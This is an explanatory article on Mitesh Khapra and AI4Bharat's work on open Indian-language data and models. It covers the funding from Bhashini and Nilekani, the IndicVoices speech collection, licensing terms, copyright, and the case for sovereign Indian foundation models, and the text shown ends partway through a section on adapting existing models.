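# Mitesh Khapra on open data, open models and sovereign Indian AI

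## Mitesh Khapra, AI4Bharat and the public record of his views

Mitesh M. Khapra is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (IIT Madras), in Chennai, who researches software that translates, transcribes and speaks Indian languages. He co-founded AI4Bharat, an IIT Madras lab that publishes datasets, models and tools for anyone to use. He has also led data collection for Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, and is principal investigator of Bodhan AI, a company that IIT Madras incubated to build AI for education. His work bears on three debates about how India should develop AI: whether language data and models should be open to everyone, whether the government should pay to collect the data, and whether the country needs its own large models.

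Khapra worked early in his career on the shortage of data for most of the world's languages. At IIT Bombay, where he finished a master's degree in 2008 and a doctorate in 2012, he wrote his thesis on reusing resources for multilingual computation, which roughly means using data prepared for one language to work on others. He then spent four and a half years at IBM Research India, where he worked on machine translation among other things, before moving to IIT Madras. These details come from the speaker's biography in *Towards transforming the Indian language technology ecosystem*, the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's notice for a talk he gave at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on 20 September 2024.

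Khapra states his starting concern most plainly in that talk. The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre also published an account of it, which cites the 2011 census as the source for the figure that two Indians chosen at random have only a 36% chance of being able to talk to each other. Khapra told the audience that nobody should have to choose between "going digital" and "staying regional".

The account does not show how the 36% was calculated, but the figure makes sense only if it includes second and third languages as well as mother tongues. In the 2011 census, about 44% of Indians reported Hindi as their mother tongue and about 8% reported Bengali, the next largest. Adding up the squares of all the languages' shares gives a chance of roughly 22% that two random people have the same mother tongue. The 36% is probably somewhat too high, since the census counts Bhojpuri and dozens of other mother tongues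 as Hindi, but it is adequate as a rough measure of how often Indians lack a common language.

Khapra said in the talk that Indian languages lacked good technology because they lacked data and because people could not access the data that existed. These are reasons to collect more data and to make it open.

### The languages and the technology

AI4Bharat aims to cover all 22 "scheduled languages", so called because they are listed in a schedule to India's constitution. They range from Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, to Bodo, Dogri and Santali, for which hardly any digital text exists. The list does not include every language spoken in India. Chandrasekhar (2026), in *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language*, compares the 22 with the 1,369 mother tongues recorded in the census, though many of those are varieties that the census groups under a scheduled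 language.

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Developers train a recogniser on many hours of recordings with matching transcripts, and it works poorly on accents, ages and dialects missing from those recordings. Its appeal in India is that a student can talk to a tutoring program in her own language instead of typing in English, an example from The Week's *New multi-lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026). Speech synthesis turns text into speech, and optical character recognition extracts text from scanned pages.

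A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on text that software has first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software that derives its tokens mainly from English tends to split words in Indian languages into more pieces, so the same sentence costs more to process. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it, and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, whenever the prediction is off. It learns most of its grammar and general knowledge in this stage. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training on examples of the behaviour the developers want, often questions paired with good answers.

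A foundation model is a model that has gone through broad pre-training and can serve as the base for many different uses. Balaraman Ravindran, a colleague of Khapra's who heads the school of data science and AI at IIT Madras, defines the term in much this way in *AI models for India*.

Sangraha, the pre-training collection that AI4Bharat released in March 2024, shows how unequal the supply of text is across languages. *Indic LLM Suite* (Khan and Khapra, 2024) puts its size at about 251 billion tokens, some of them English. Hindi had 34.5 billion tokens, while Dogri, a language of Jammu, had 60,000, no more text than a short novel. A year later Khapra spoke of ten trillion tokens as the goal, about forty times the size of Sangraha.

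### AI4Bharat, Bhashini and their money

AI4Bharat began in 2019. Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India's Intelligence Infrastructure?*, a post on an investors' blog and so a weak source, names Khapra and two researchers then at Microsoft, Pratyush Kumar and Anoop Kunchukuttan, as part of the early group. The lab's stated mission is to bring AI for Indian languages level with AI for English through open-source datasets, models and applications. Its first language models, IndicBERT in 2020 and IndicBART in 2021, were small, and the team pre-trained both from scratch on whatever data it could find.

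Even so, Indian languages were far behind in 2021 on translation, speech recognition and most other tasks, according to the Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre's account of the 2024 talk. Khapra said that having people write or record everything by hand would cost too much, so the lab followed an approach that had worked for English. It gathered a great deal of noisy material from the web, added a small amount of clean material made by people, and trained one model on many languages together so that the larger languages would help the smaller ones. Much of the effort went into engineering, such as building data pipelines and keeping large training runs efficient.

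Producing the clean material took money, which came from two sources in 2022. AI4Bharat reported a government grant of Rs 47 crore (470 million rupees, about $6 million) to create open datasets for Bhashini between March 2022 and March 2024. It reported another Rs 32 crore from Nandan Nilekani, the co-founder of the software company Infosys, who played a large part in India's digital identity and payment systems. Nilekani's philanthropy and the EkStep Foundation, which supports digital infrastructure and learning, fund the Nilekani Centre at AI4Bharat. Inc42's *Nandan Nilekani Commits Second Grant To AI4Bharat* dates a second grant to after March 2025. Entrepreneur India's *Nandan Nilekani Increases Support to AI4Bharat* says this grant brought his total to Rs 70 crore, well above the original Bhashini grant.

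Microsoft, Google and Nvidia also support the lab with research grants and computing credits, as AI4Bharat acknowledges on its website. These ties are relevant to Khapra's views on openness, because his lab relies on the state and donors to keep paying for data that it gives away, and the companies providing computing credits are among those best placed to use the results.

Most of the public money has come through Bhashini. In a 2025 answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, the government described Bhashini as part of a national translation mission for the 22 scheduled languages and as an example of sovereign AI. By "sovereign" it meant that India should develop and manage the technology itself, with domestic infrastructure, data and talent. *Digital India Bhashini Division enables availability of advanced AI models* reports that the programme now serves more than 500 government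 websites and handles over 15 million requests a day.

Khapra is principal investigator of its Data Management Unit, which builds datasets for translation, speech recognition, speech synthesis and character recognition. Much of this work is fieldwork. AI4Bharat describes a pilot in Assam that recorded five or six people at a time in separate hotel rooms; in later rounds, coordinators went to people's homes so they didn't have to travel. In Jammu, a women's college lent six rooms, a local literary society brought in older speakers, and the drive collected 157 hours of Dogri, which has almost no data in Sangraha. Partner organisations do the same work elsewhere. One of them, DesiCrew, employs rural workers and covers eight languages in 238 districts.

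Bhashini has other sources besides the unit. Amitabh Nag, the programme's chief executive, told a conference in Delhi on 3 December 2026 that for some languages Bhashini had begun by sending people out with pictures and recording what speakers said about the pictures. IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026) reports him saying that Bhashini also asks the public for voluntary contributions, and that state governments increasingly run their own campaigns, some paid and some unpaid.

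According to Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* (2026), Pratyush Kumar and Vivek Raghavan founded Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, in 2023, and Kumar is its chief executive. Entrepreneur India's *Five Things to Know About Mitesh Khapra's Work* describes Khapra as collaborating with Sarvam on a foundation model for the government. Khapra and Kumar share a history and some projects, but Kumar speaks for a company with investors, and his statements are not evidence of Khapra's views.

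Khapra's newest post is at Bodhan AI, which applies the lab's approach to schooling. Sachdeva (2026), in *ChatGPT for education?*, compares it to the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the shared systems that competing payment apps use. Bodhan AI is similarly to supply common AI services, on which states, schools and education companies would build their own apps. It released its first four models in September 2026, in partnership with AI4Bharat.

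### What he has said, and where

Most of the public record of Khapra's views on these questions consists of six items, some closer to his own words than others.

The earliest and fullest source here for Khapra's views is *Indic LLM Suite*, a long article that AI4Bharat published on 14 March 2024. It makes the case for an open-source "Indian LLM" and lists the data such a model would need. Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan is the first author and Khapra the second, and they write as "we" throughout. It is fair to hold Khapra to the argument because he put his name to it, though any particular phrase may be Khan's.

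The source for the September 2024 talk is the organisers' account, with a short abstract. The account paraphrases Khapra in the third person and quotes little beyond his phrases about going digital and staying regional. It is good evidence of the topics he chose and their order, but much weaker evidence of how strongly he stated his views.

The ten-trillion-token project reached the press in March 2025, through remarks to *The Economic Times*. *AI4Bharat to collect ten trillion tokens of data to power AI* (Mathew, 2025) outlines the project, which covers text ranging from everyday conversation to technical documents. Inc42's *AI4Bharat Collecting 10 Tn Tokens To Build Next Generation Of AI Services* quotes Khapra as saying, "Our data, models and scripts are open sourced." He added that the tokens were needed so that models would support Indian languages "not as an afterthought". The quotations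 are short and fit everything else he has said, but Inc42 calls the lab a company, so its paraphrases deserve a little more caution.

In 2025 Khapra also gave a podcast interview to Prayank Swaroop, a partner at the venture capital firm Accel. The blurb for *Building AI4Bharat*, subtitled "Why India Needs Its Own AI Stack", opens by calling it almost a consensus that India cannot build its AI future on "borrowed code". That wording comes from Accel, which invests in start-ups, and can't be attributed to Khapra. The page has no transcript, and its summary of Khapra's remarks is mostly about how the lab fills gaps in data while staying open-source.

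In August 2025, TIME listed Khapra among the "innovators" in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*. Indian outlets widely repeated the accompanying profile by Tharin Pillay, and its statements have circulated more than any others in the record. Connected to India distinguishes what TIME wrote from what Khapra told the magazine. The much-repeated figure that AI4Bharat supplies 80% of Bhashini's data is TIME's, as is the estimate that the lab's researchers visited almost 500 of India's roughly 700 districts. Khapra himself explained that Indian language technology trails English "because we do not have enough data for Indian languages".

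Two outlets quote Khapra differently on how doctoral students in India used to work on English and now work on Indian languages. In Entrepreneur India's version, the students of fifteen years ago "would end up working on English problems", while in NDTV's *IIT Madras Professor Mitesh Khapra Named Among TIME's 100 Most Influential People* they "would mostly focus on English-related problems". At least one of these quotations is a paraphrase, so although their meaning is much the same, neither is reliable evidence of his exact words.

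This affects the most political sentence attributed to him, that without learning to build foundation models India will remain in a "perpetually dependent position". Entrepreneur India prints it as a direct quotation but does not name the interview it comes from, so the setting and the question he was answering are unknown. The sentence is consistent with his work with Sarvam, and he very likely said it or something close to it.

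Khapra's most recent remarks in the record date from 4 September 2026, when Bodhan AI released its models. The Week reports him saying, as principal investigator, that Bodhan AI "aims to build with the ecosystem, not compete with it" and that a common layer would spare institutions from duplicating one another's work. The sentence about the ecosystem appears twice in the article, and the surrounding text reads like a launch announcement. Because Khapra was speaking for the organisation at a launch, the remark is better evidence of Bodhan AI's policy than of his own views.

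Nearly all of this is about what language data exists, how to get more of it, and what models trained on it can do. The record contains few direct statements by Khapra on national policy. In 2023 he opened a session on building large language models at a summit of the Global Partnership on AI, but the post that Connected to India reproduces records only that he introduced the technology. He comes closest to a policy programme in the March 2024 article, where he and Khan call for a "massive country-wide effort" to gather and digitise Indian material and suggest that India could follow Japan's guidelines on AI and copyright. The record has almost nothing in his own voice on how the government should divide its AI budget, which companies it should back, or what conditions it should attach to the money.

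## Open licences and data collection as public infrastructure

Khapra's case for openness starts from cost. In his September 2024 talk he put the lag in Indian-language technology down to missing data and a lack of "data democratisation", or shared access. The Kotak IISc AI-ML Centre account of the talk works out what it would cost to make the missing data by hand, for 22 languages, with a million sentences in each, 15 words to a sentence and Rs 3 a word:

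22 × 1,000,000 × 15 × Rs 3 = Rs 990 million, or Rs 99 crore

That is about $12 million, roughly twice the government's first Bhashini grant to AI4Bharat. The account gives it as the price of a speech recognition corpus. Buyers usually pay by the word for translation and by the hour for speech, so the organisers may have attached the sum to the wrong task. Either way, a government could easily afford it, but it is a large amount for a university lab or a young company.

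Khapra used the estimate to explain why his lab turned to cheaper web data, but it also supports sharing data. If five builders each paid for the full set, to use an illustration that is not his, they would spend Rs 495 crore, including Rs 396 crore on duplicates. Real companies would be more selective. If each bought only the five largest languages, at Rs 4.5 crore per language, they would spend Rs 112.5 crore in total. That is more than it would cost to collect all 22 languages once, and it would leave 17 of them without data.

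In *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem*, a policy report on India, Kaur, Mathew and colleagues call this a market failure, because companies collect the data their own products need, in profitable languages. They want the state to fund large general-purpose speech datasets as public goods, and compare such datasets to Aadhaar, the national identity system that banks and other services build on. Khapra sat on the report's advisory board but did not write it. His lab holds a similar view. *AI4Bharat*, the lab's entry on the website of CeRAI, IIT Madras's centre for responsible AI, describes open resources for Indian languages as a "digital public good".

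### Collecting the speech

The best evidence of what public money bought is IndicVoices, a speech collection (Javed, Nawale et al., *IndicVoices*, 2024). Khapra is the paper's last author, and it credits him with conceiving and directing the project. By March 2024 the team had collected 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts, covering all 22 scheduled languages. Transcribers had finished 1,639 of those hours.

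The team chose speakers by quota. In each district, each of four age groups and each of four education levels, including no schooling, had to make up at least 15% of the speakers. Blue-collar workers, white-collar workers and the unemployed each had to make up at least 10%, and men and women were to be equal in number. The team deliberately set minimums that added up to less than 100%, because a rural district may have few postgraduates to record.

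Speakers mostly used their own phones, so the recordings reflect the microphones and background noise that a working system would have to handle. They read some sentences aloud, acted out tasks such as paying a bill, and answered questions on subjects they had picked. When asked about a tourist attraction, people in Madurai overwhelmingly talked about the Meenakshi Amman Temple, so the team added hints to steer them towards other places. Pairs of strangers also played roles, such as shopkeeper and customer, over an ordinary telephone line.

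Each session took one to four hours, and the team paid each speaker half a day's local wage. Recruiters explained the pay and the purpose beforehand. A coordinator then explained them again, asked the speaker to sign a consent form and stayed for the whole session. Speakers could skip any task. IIT Madras's ethics committee approved the procedure after asking for all instructions to be in the speaker's own language.

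Some of the people in the field cheated. Checkers found false ages and genders, some entered to fill quotas, and the same voice under several identities. In response, the team asked each speaker for a short identity video, which female staff checked and then deleted. Women who did not want to record one could take a live call instead.

Accounts differ on how far the collection reached. Javed and colleagues planned to cover 408 of India's 742 districts, and said their budget would force them to skip about 40% of the districts for languages such as Hindi and Urdu. In 2025, TIME put the number at almost 500. Inc42 quoted Khapra that year as saying the lab had "gone to almost every district in the country", which looks like an exaggeration. TIME also put the lab's share of Bhashini's data at 80%, which DT Next's *Meet the IIT Madras prof named by TIME* restates as around 80% of the datasets.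 Neither version makes clear whether the share is of hours, sentences or files. Since Bhashini pays the lab to run its data unit, a high share mostly reflects how the programme divided the work.

The recordings improved the technology. Javed and colleagues trained a small speech recogniser on IndicVoices alone and compared it with large companies' systems of the time. On Hindi it got 15% of words wrong, against 20.5% for Google's system and 27.2% for Microsoft's. On Marathi the figures were 18.2%, 30.7% and 44.6%. The model also handled Bodo and Santali, which none of the other systems in the comparison supported. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training data, which favoured the lab's model, but the gaps are so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of them.

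*IndicVoices-R* (2024) describes how researchers cleaned up the same recordings to train speech synthesis software, which gave them between 9 and 175 hours in each of the 22 languages from 10,496 speakers. They didn't have to return to the districts, and open data is meant to avoid that kind of repeated collection. But the reuse also raises a question about consent, since the original paper listed many further uses for the recordings but not speech synthesis.

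### Text and the ten-trillion-token goal

A text dataset is harder to judge by its total size. By Khan and Khapra's own count, about 163 billion of the 251 billion tokens in Sangraha are synthetic. The team used its own software to translate all of English Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, into 14 Indian languages. It then converted the translations into Roman letters, which many Indians use when they type. The converted text makes up 72 billion of the synthetic tokens and repeats the content of the other 90 billion.

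Khan and Khapra defend the translations by arguing that much of the world's knowledge, and much writing about India, exists mainly in English. That is a fair reason to include them, but a model trained on them learns facts from translated English Wikipedia articles, while Khan and Khapra's stated aim was a model that knows how Indians live and talk.

For the verified part of Sangraha, people checked each website, and the team added scanned documents and transcripts. This part has 64.3 billion tokens. Without the English, it has about 51.5 billion, a fifth of the headline total. Hindi has 12.6 billion verified tokens, about 210,000 times Dogri's 0.06 million. Translation did not narrow that gap, because the team produced no synthetic text for Dogri or seven other languages.

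The ten trillion tokens that Khapra named as a goal in 2025 would be nearly 200 times the verified Indian-language text in Sangraha, though he said the total would include synthetic data. He was speaking at an event held by People+ai, a Nilekani-backed group that has its own project with the same target. The project's page, *Ten Trillion Tokens*, proposes starting with the ten most spoken languages, which would again leave Dogri and Santali until later. It also says that one to ten trillion tokens are needed in every language, which is a much larger target than the project's name implies.

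The page lists many possible sources of data, including courtroom recordings, essay competitions and programmes licensed from Doordarshan, the public broadcaster. It describes three projects as under way: a literature survey, more realistic tests of speech recognition, and prototypes of applications that would generate data. The goal still appears to be unmet, and because the page gives no count of tokens collected, outsiders can't tell how much of it either group has reached.

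### What "open" covers

Khapra uses the term "open source" for the lab's data, models and scripts, which give users quite different powers. With open data, anyone can download the recordings or text and train something new. Open-source code is the software for collecting or processing the data. Open weights are the parameters of a finished model, which users can run and adapt even if they can't see what it was trained on. With a hosted API, customers send audio or text to a model on the provider's computers and get a result back, but the provider can raise the price or switch the service off.

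Shaastra's *The open-source edge in AI* notes a continuing dispute over whether weights alone are enough to make a model open. The terms of the actual releases differ a good deal:

| Release | Kind of openness | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| IndicVoices recordings (2024) | Open data | CC-BY-4.0: any use, including commercial, with credit |
| IndicVoices collection tools (2024) | Open-source code | MIT licence: almost no conditions |
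| Bodhan AI's four models (2026) | Open weights | Indic Open Model License: free for most uses, with conditions |
| Bodhan AI's hosted service (2026) | API | Payment by use |

AI4Bharat's older models are not uniformly open either, as at least one, for speech translation, has a licence that excludes commercial use.

The September 2026 models cover speech recognition, speech synthesis, translation and character recognition, and the team built them partly on Nvidia's models and software. Bodhan AI's page for the speech recogniser, *Indic-Transcribe-core*, explains the licence in plain language. Companies can use the model in their own products without paying, but they must credit Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat and apply the same licence to any adapted version they pass on. A product that passes 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue needs a separate commercial licence. The licence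 also bans certain uses, including mass surveillance, cloning a real person's voice without consent, and companion apps that simulate romance. Users must share their contact details before downloading either this model or the character-recognition model, *IndicOCR*. Some of IndicOCR's components come from other developers under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

These terms are generous, but the accurate description is "open weights" rather than "open source", because the usual definition of open source does not allow restrictions on who may use the software or for what.

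The licence requires a company that wants to run the models as a service for other businesses to get Bodhan AI's written permission, unless it publicly releases an equally capable open version within 90 days. Non-profit, government and academic users are exempt. Bodhan AI sells such a service itself at very low prices. Analytics Vidhya's *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* lists a price of Rs 0.10 for a minute of audio. The condition may be a sensible way to stop a large cloud company from reselling public work, but it also gives Bodhan AI a say over its own competitors. That fits awkwardly with Khapra's statement at the launch that Bodhan AI aims to build with the ecosystem and not compete with it.

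### Who gains from openness

Khapra's most practical argument is that others can build on his lab's work. He told *The Economic Times*, in remarks relayed by Inc42, that several start-ups and academic institutes were building their own models on the lab's data in 2025. According to TIME, nearly every Indian start-up working on voice technology relies on that data. DT Next reports that the lab's models help the Supreme Court translate documents and power a voice bot through which farmers report problems with subsidies. More generally, 76% of start-ups in a survey by India's competition regulator built their applications on open-source technology, according to Carnegie India (2026).

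He also credits open data with shifting Indian doctoral students from English-language problems to Indian-language ones. *Who Is Mitesh Khapra?* (Ritesh Kumar, 2025) reports that he told TIME the shift came "with these datasets available". This is plausible, because a doctoral student cannot spend years recording speech before starting the research. But he was describing an impression, and the global rise of language models and new government money could have produced the same shift.

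Another argument is that closed tools do not suit work on India's scale. Kaur and colleagues state it directly and warn that proprietary systems tend to favour profitable languages. Khapra's support for this argument is clearer from his lab's practice than from his public statements. For the fieldwork, Javed and colleagues chose Karya, an open-source recording app from Microsoft that works offline, and modified it to show speakers hints and a running total of their recorded time. They would have needed the owner's permission to make these changes to a closed product.

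Khapra returned to the cost argument in September 2026, saying that with a common layer, institutions would not each have to "duplicate the same work" (Vishnukumar, 2026, *IIT Madras’ Bodhan AI, AI4Bharat launches four open models for Indian languages*). The argument is strongest for data, because a second recording of the same kind of speech adds little. It is weaker for models, because competing teams try different methods and a single common layer would pass its mistakes on to every school that used it. For example, *IndicOCR* reads 96% of Hindi words on printed pages correctly, but only 52% of Kashmiri words.

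Google and Meta can also use the data without paying India anything, which is an obvious objection to releasing it openly. Connected to India relays TIME's report that Khapra welcomes such use, because better Hindi or Marathi in those companies' products would benefit the whole country. Business Today's *IIT Madras professor Mitesh Khapra joins Elon Musk, Sam Altman* (2025) says that he has often made this point. He is right that copying data does not use it up, and that Indian users gain from better products whoever makes them.

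His answer is weaker for Indian companies that compete with those giants, because a dataset is worth most to whoever has the most computing power to train on it. A related concern appears in the abstract of a talk about Tattle, a project that works on detecting online abuse. The abstract, posted on FOSS United, the site of an Indian free-software group, says that open datasets may widen the power gap between their creators and the corporations that build large models.

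So far the results do not strongly support either the fear that Google would overtake Indian developers or Khapra's prediction that Google's users would benefit. In Bodhan AI's 2026 comparison across 15 languages and dialects, its own speech recogniser had a word error rate of 8.7%, compared with 10.7% for Sarvam's and 21.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is a general-purpose model that Google has since replaced, and it is not known whether it was trained on IndicVoices. Still, more than two years after the data became free to use, Indian developers were well ahead of Google on Indian speech.

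The new licence also complicates his answer. Google can still train on the IndicVoices recordings for free, but it would have to negotiate before putting Bodhan AI's models into a product as large as Android. If free use by large companies is good for India, it is not obvious why that should apply to data but not to models. Khapra has not publicly explained the difference, but the most likely reason is that Bodhan AI needs an income.

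### What the speakers get

The people who supplied the voices are a harder case. Manu Chopra, a co-founder of Karya, a data company with the same name as the recording app, told Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that he does not want an "extractive system", in which "communities contribute data and someone else makes all the money". His company collects speech for groups including AI4Bharat, so he has direct experience of the work and an interest in how buyers pay for it.

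IndicVoices paid its speakers fairly for their time, but they earn nothing more if a company later builds a profitable product on the recordings. Assuming half a day's wage averaged Rs 250, all 16,237 speakers together received about Rs 41 lakh (4.1 million rupees). This is less than 1% of the Rs 47 crore Bhashini grant, although the grant also covered a great deal of translation and transcription.

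An AI4Bharat linguist told Kaur and colleagues that many contributors wanted to preserve their language and improve the technology they use every day, as well as earn money. That is believable, though the claim comes from the lab rather than the speakers. Kaur and colleagues suggest sharing benefits with communities and putting publicly funded datasets under "copyleft" licences, which oblige anyone who distributes an adapted version to share it on the same terms. Bodhan AI's licence has a similar rule for its models, but there is none for the IndicVoices recordings, which came from the public.

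Consent is a related problem. Kaur and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Baidu recorded 9,600 speakers under agreements that did not allow public release, and could not practically go back to thousands of people for wider permission. AI4Bharat avoided this by explaining the possible uses before recording. But consent given for speech recognition is a weaker basis for training software that speaks, and nobody can recall an open dataset once others have copied it. Kaur and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the research exemption in India's 2023 data-protection law covers AI training. In his recorded remarks, Khapra does not address how far the original consent extends, and on benefit-sharing he says only that better technology helps everyone.

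### Paying for upkeep

Grants pay for data collection more readily than for the years of storage, downloads and corrections that follow. The problem is worse for speech because audio files are much larger than text. Kaur and colleagues want the state to fund hosting as permanent infrastructure, using pooled public, philanthropic and commercial money. Khapra has said little about this, but his organisations are testing a way to earn income. Bodhan AI can charge for its hosted service and for licences to very large users, while its education apps are to stay free for learners, teachers and partner states, according to Free Press Journal's *Bodhan AI, IIT Madras & NVIDIA Launch Open AI Models* (2026). That income would support models, but the datasets are free for anyone to download and have no comparable source of funding.

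State governments may take on some of the work. IANS reports that Goa's government is collecting Konkani data with Bhashini, in a drive the chief minister launched. Sangraha has only about 10 million Konkani tokens, so even a modest campaign would make a difference. It would also make the language's data depend on the priorities of whoever governs Goa.

### Copyright

Khan and Khapra want to digitise every Indian-language book in every library, which would run into copyright. Their article addresses this in half a sentence, proposing either a clear framework or simply following Japan's guidelines. Japanese law lets people copy works for analysis, including AI training, without paying the copyright owner, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner. Sangraha already raises the same problem, since it contains song lyrics, film subtitles and transcripts of about 80,000 hours of Hindi videos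 from YouTube.

India has been moving in a different direction. Kaur and colleagues describe a compulsory licence proposed by a committee that the commerce ministry's department for industry and internal trade set up. AI developers could train without permission on any work they had lawfully obtained, but they would owe royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee. A central body would collect the money and pass it on to rights holders. Companies already selling systems trained on copyrighted work would also have to pay for past use. The proposal was still open for comment when Kaur and colleagues wrote, and they doubted that officials could set fair rates, collect from global companies or find the owners of unregistered works.

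The proposal solves only part of Khapra's problem. It would allow a company to train a model on a Tamil novel, but AI4Bharat wants to publish the text itself so that others can train on it, and a right to train does not obviously include a right to distribute copies. Japan's exception is usually read as covering the sharing of a dataset for analysis, which may be why Khan and Khapra found it attractive. Khapra has not said whether he would accept royalties, or what an open library of Indian books should pay living authors.

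## Whether India needs its own foundation models

Khan and Khapra wanted those books, web pages and videos to train an Indian language model. The need for one was not obvious in March 2024, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, already wrote decent Hindi and Tamil. Khan and Khapra themselves asked why people shouldn't just use GPT-4 directly, or translate each question into English, have an English model answer it, and translate the answer back.

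They gave four reasons. The models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, produced up to four times as many tokens for text in Indian languages as for English text with similar content. The models worked adequately in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Urdu but did poorly in smaller languages such as Odia, Kashmiri and Dogri. They also got more facts wrong in Indian languages. GPT-3.5 recognised Yercaud, a hill station in Tamil Nadu, when asked in English, but its answers in Hindi and Telugu were wildly inaccurate. Even in English, the models often got questions wrong when the answers depended on Indian culture.

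These reasons are stronger objections to using GPT-4 directly than to translating questions into English and the answers back. A model that receives every question in English doesn't have to process Kashmiri, and it can draw on its existing knowledge of Yercaud. The remaining problems are the cultural gap and translation errors. In *Developing Indian Language Technology for the AI Age*, Khapra's colleague Kunchukuttan (2025) called this translation approach a strong baseline, but also listed its limitations among the reasons models perform worse in languages other than English.

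Khan and Khapra concluded that India needed a good open-source "Indian LLM". They chose "Indian" over "Indic", the usual term for the languages, because they wanted the model to do more than write languages such as Marathi and Telugu. It would also understand regional customs, historical references and how people in different places phrase questions, including in English.

In their breakfast example, a user asks for a healthy breakfast, and a model trained on translated Western examples suggests oatmeal. The Hindi may be flawless, but many Indians would expect idli (steamed rice cakes) or poha (flattened rice). In the owl example, "wise owl" is a compliment in English, but calling someone an owl (*ullu*) in Hindi means calling them a fool. Developers who teach a model about insults by translating English ones will therefore teach it some of the wrong words.

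Both examples are objections to translated training data, but they don't show that a model has to be Indian from the start of training. Khan and Khapra relied on translation themselves because so little original material existed. They translated English question-and-answer sets into 14 Indian languages. For about 43,000 conversations, they collected prompts from the public, translated them into English for an English model to answer, and translated the answers back. They admitted this was far from ideal but said one had to start somewhere.

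### How newer models compare

The fourfold token figure is now mostly out of date for the leading closed models. Two months after the article, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer. On OpenAI's sample sentence, the count fell from 90 tokens to 31 in Hindi and from 145 to 33 in Gujarati, while the English version took 24. The sample is a single short greeting that favors the new tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's that needs fewer tokens in all 25 Indian languages tested, typically about a quarter fewer. Its developers have not yet trained a model with it, so nobody knows whether using fewer tokens also leads to better answers.

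Open models have made less progress. *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025) compares two closed models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Meta's open-weight Llama 4 in five Indian languages. It reports a significant gap between closed and open models in the Dravidian languages, the southern family that includes Tamil and Malayalam. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model built from an existing one that used 2.05 tokens per word in Hindi and 4.97 in Malayalam, whereas English usually takes about 1.3. The Malayalam figure overstates the problem, because the language often puts into one word what English spreads over several. Still, the extra tokens raise costs, slow answers and leave room for less text in a conversation.

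The change in factual accuracy has been larger. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's test score in other languages as a percentage of its score in English. The table compares the October 2025 figures with the 2026 figures and includes Yoruba, a Nigerian language, as an example of a language with much less text online.

| Language | Best model, 2025 | Weakest model, 2025 | Best model, 2026 | Weakest model, 2026 |
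|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

The 2025 scores come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, translated into each language by professional translators. The 2026 models ran at maximum reasoning effort, so a person using a cheap chatbot on ordinary settings may see a wider gap. Even so, the results are good evidence against the worry behind the Yercaud example. The questions are the same in both languages, so a model that does almost equally well in Hindi must be carrying over most of its knowledge. However, picking one of four answers is easier than describing a town unprompted, and an exam written for Americans tests little knowledge of hill stations in Tamil Nadu.

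Hindi and Bengali are the only Indian languages in Anthropic's table, so it provides no direct evidence about Odia, Kashmiri or Dogri. Speech tests cover more Indian languages. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) describes a benchmark with 536 hours of speech from 36,691 people in 15 languages. Bodhan AI ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro on it and found error rates of 9.3% in Hindi, 25.7% in Odia and 27.2% in Maithili. The benchmark leaves out Kashmiri, Dogri, Santali and Bodo.

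Human ratings of translation are harder to interpret. *Indic Translate*, Bodhan AI's information page for its translation model, reports a comparison of an earlier version with a rival from the start-up Sarvam on 100 sentences per language. Evaluators rejected both translations for 43 sentences in Manipuri and 31 in Telugu, but only three in Hindi and two in Santali. Language size alone does not explain these differences, since Telugu has tens of millions of speakers and Santali has far fewer. Some evaluators were probably much stricter than others.

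Khan and Khapra's complaint has held up best on cultural knowledge, though there are few recent measurements. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions written by Indian experts on subjects such as food, literature and everyday life, in 12 languages. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, scored about 35%. OpenAI had kept questions that its earlier models got wrong, so the low score is partly by design, and GPT-5 is now well out of date. Exam-based tests from 2024 showed a similar pattern, with models doing worse in the humanities and law than in science. Anthropic is now working with Karya, the speech-data company, and others on tests of locally relevant tasks in fields such as farming and law, which suggests that translated exams don't already cover them.

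### From scratch, by adaptation, or through foreign labs

The remaining gaps justify better data and training, but Indian developers can improve both without building a model from scratch. Khan and Khapra never quite say that developers must start from scratch. They ask for an open model with knowledge of India and describe the data it should be trained on.

Developers who train a model from scratch start with random parameters, design their own tokenizer and choose how much of the training text is in each language, so they do not have to add any language later. But finding enough text is difficult. Kunchukuttan estimates that modern models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. The verified Indian-language text in Sangraha would supply less than 1% of even ten trillion, so most of the rest would have to be English, code or machine translation.

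Adaptation starts with a model that someone else has trained. Developers add common pieces of Indian-language words to its tokenizer and give each new token an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. They then continue pre-training the model on Indian text, and finally fine-tune it. By early 2024 several groups had done this with Meta's Llama 2, and AI4Bharat had its own fine-tuned chat model, Airavata.

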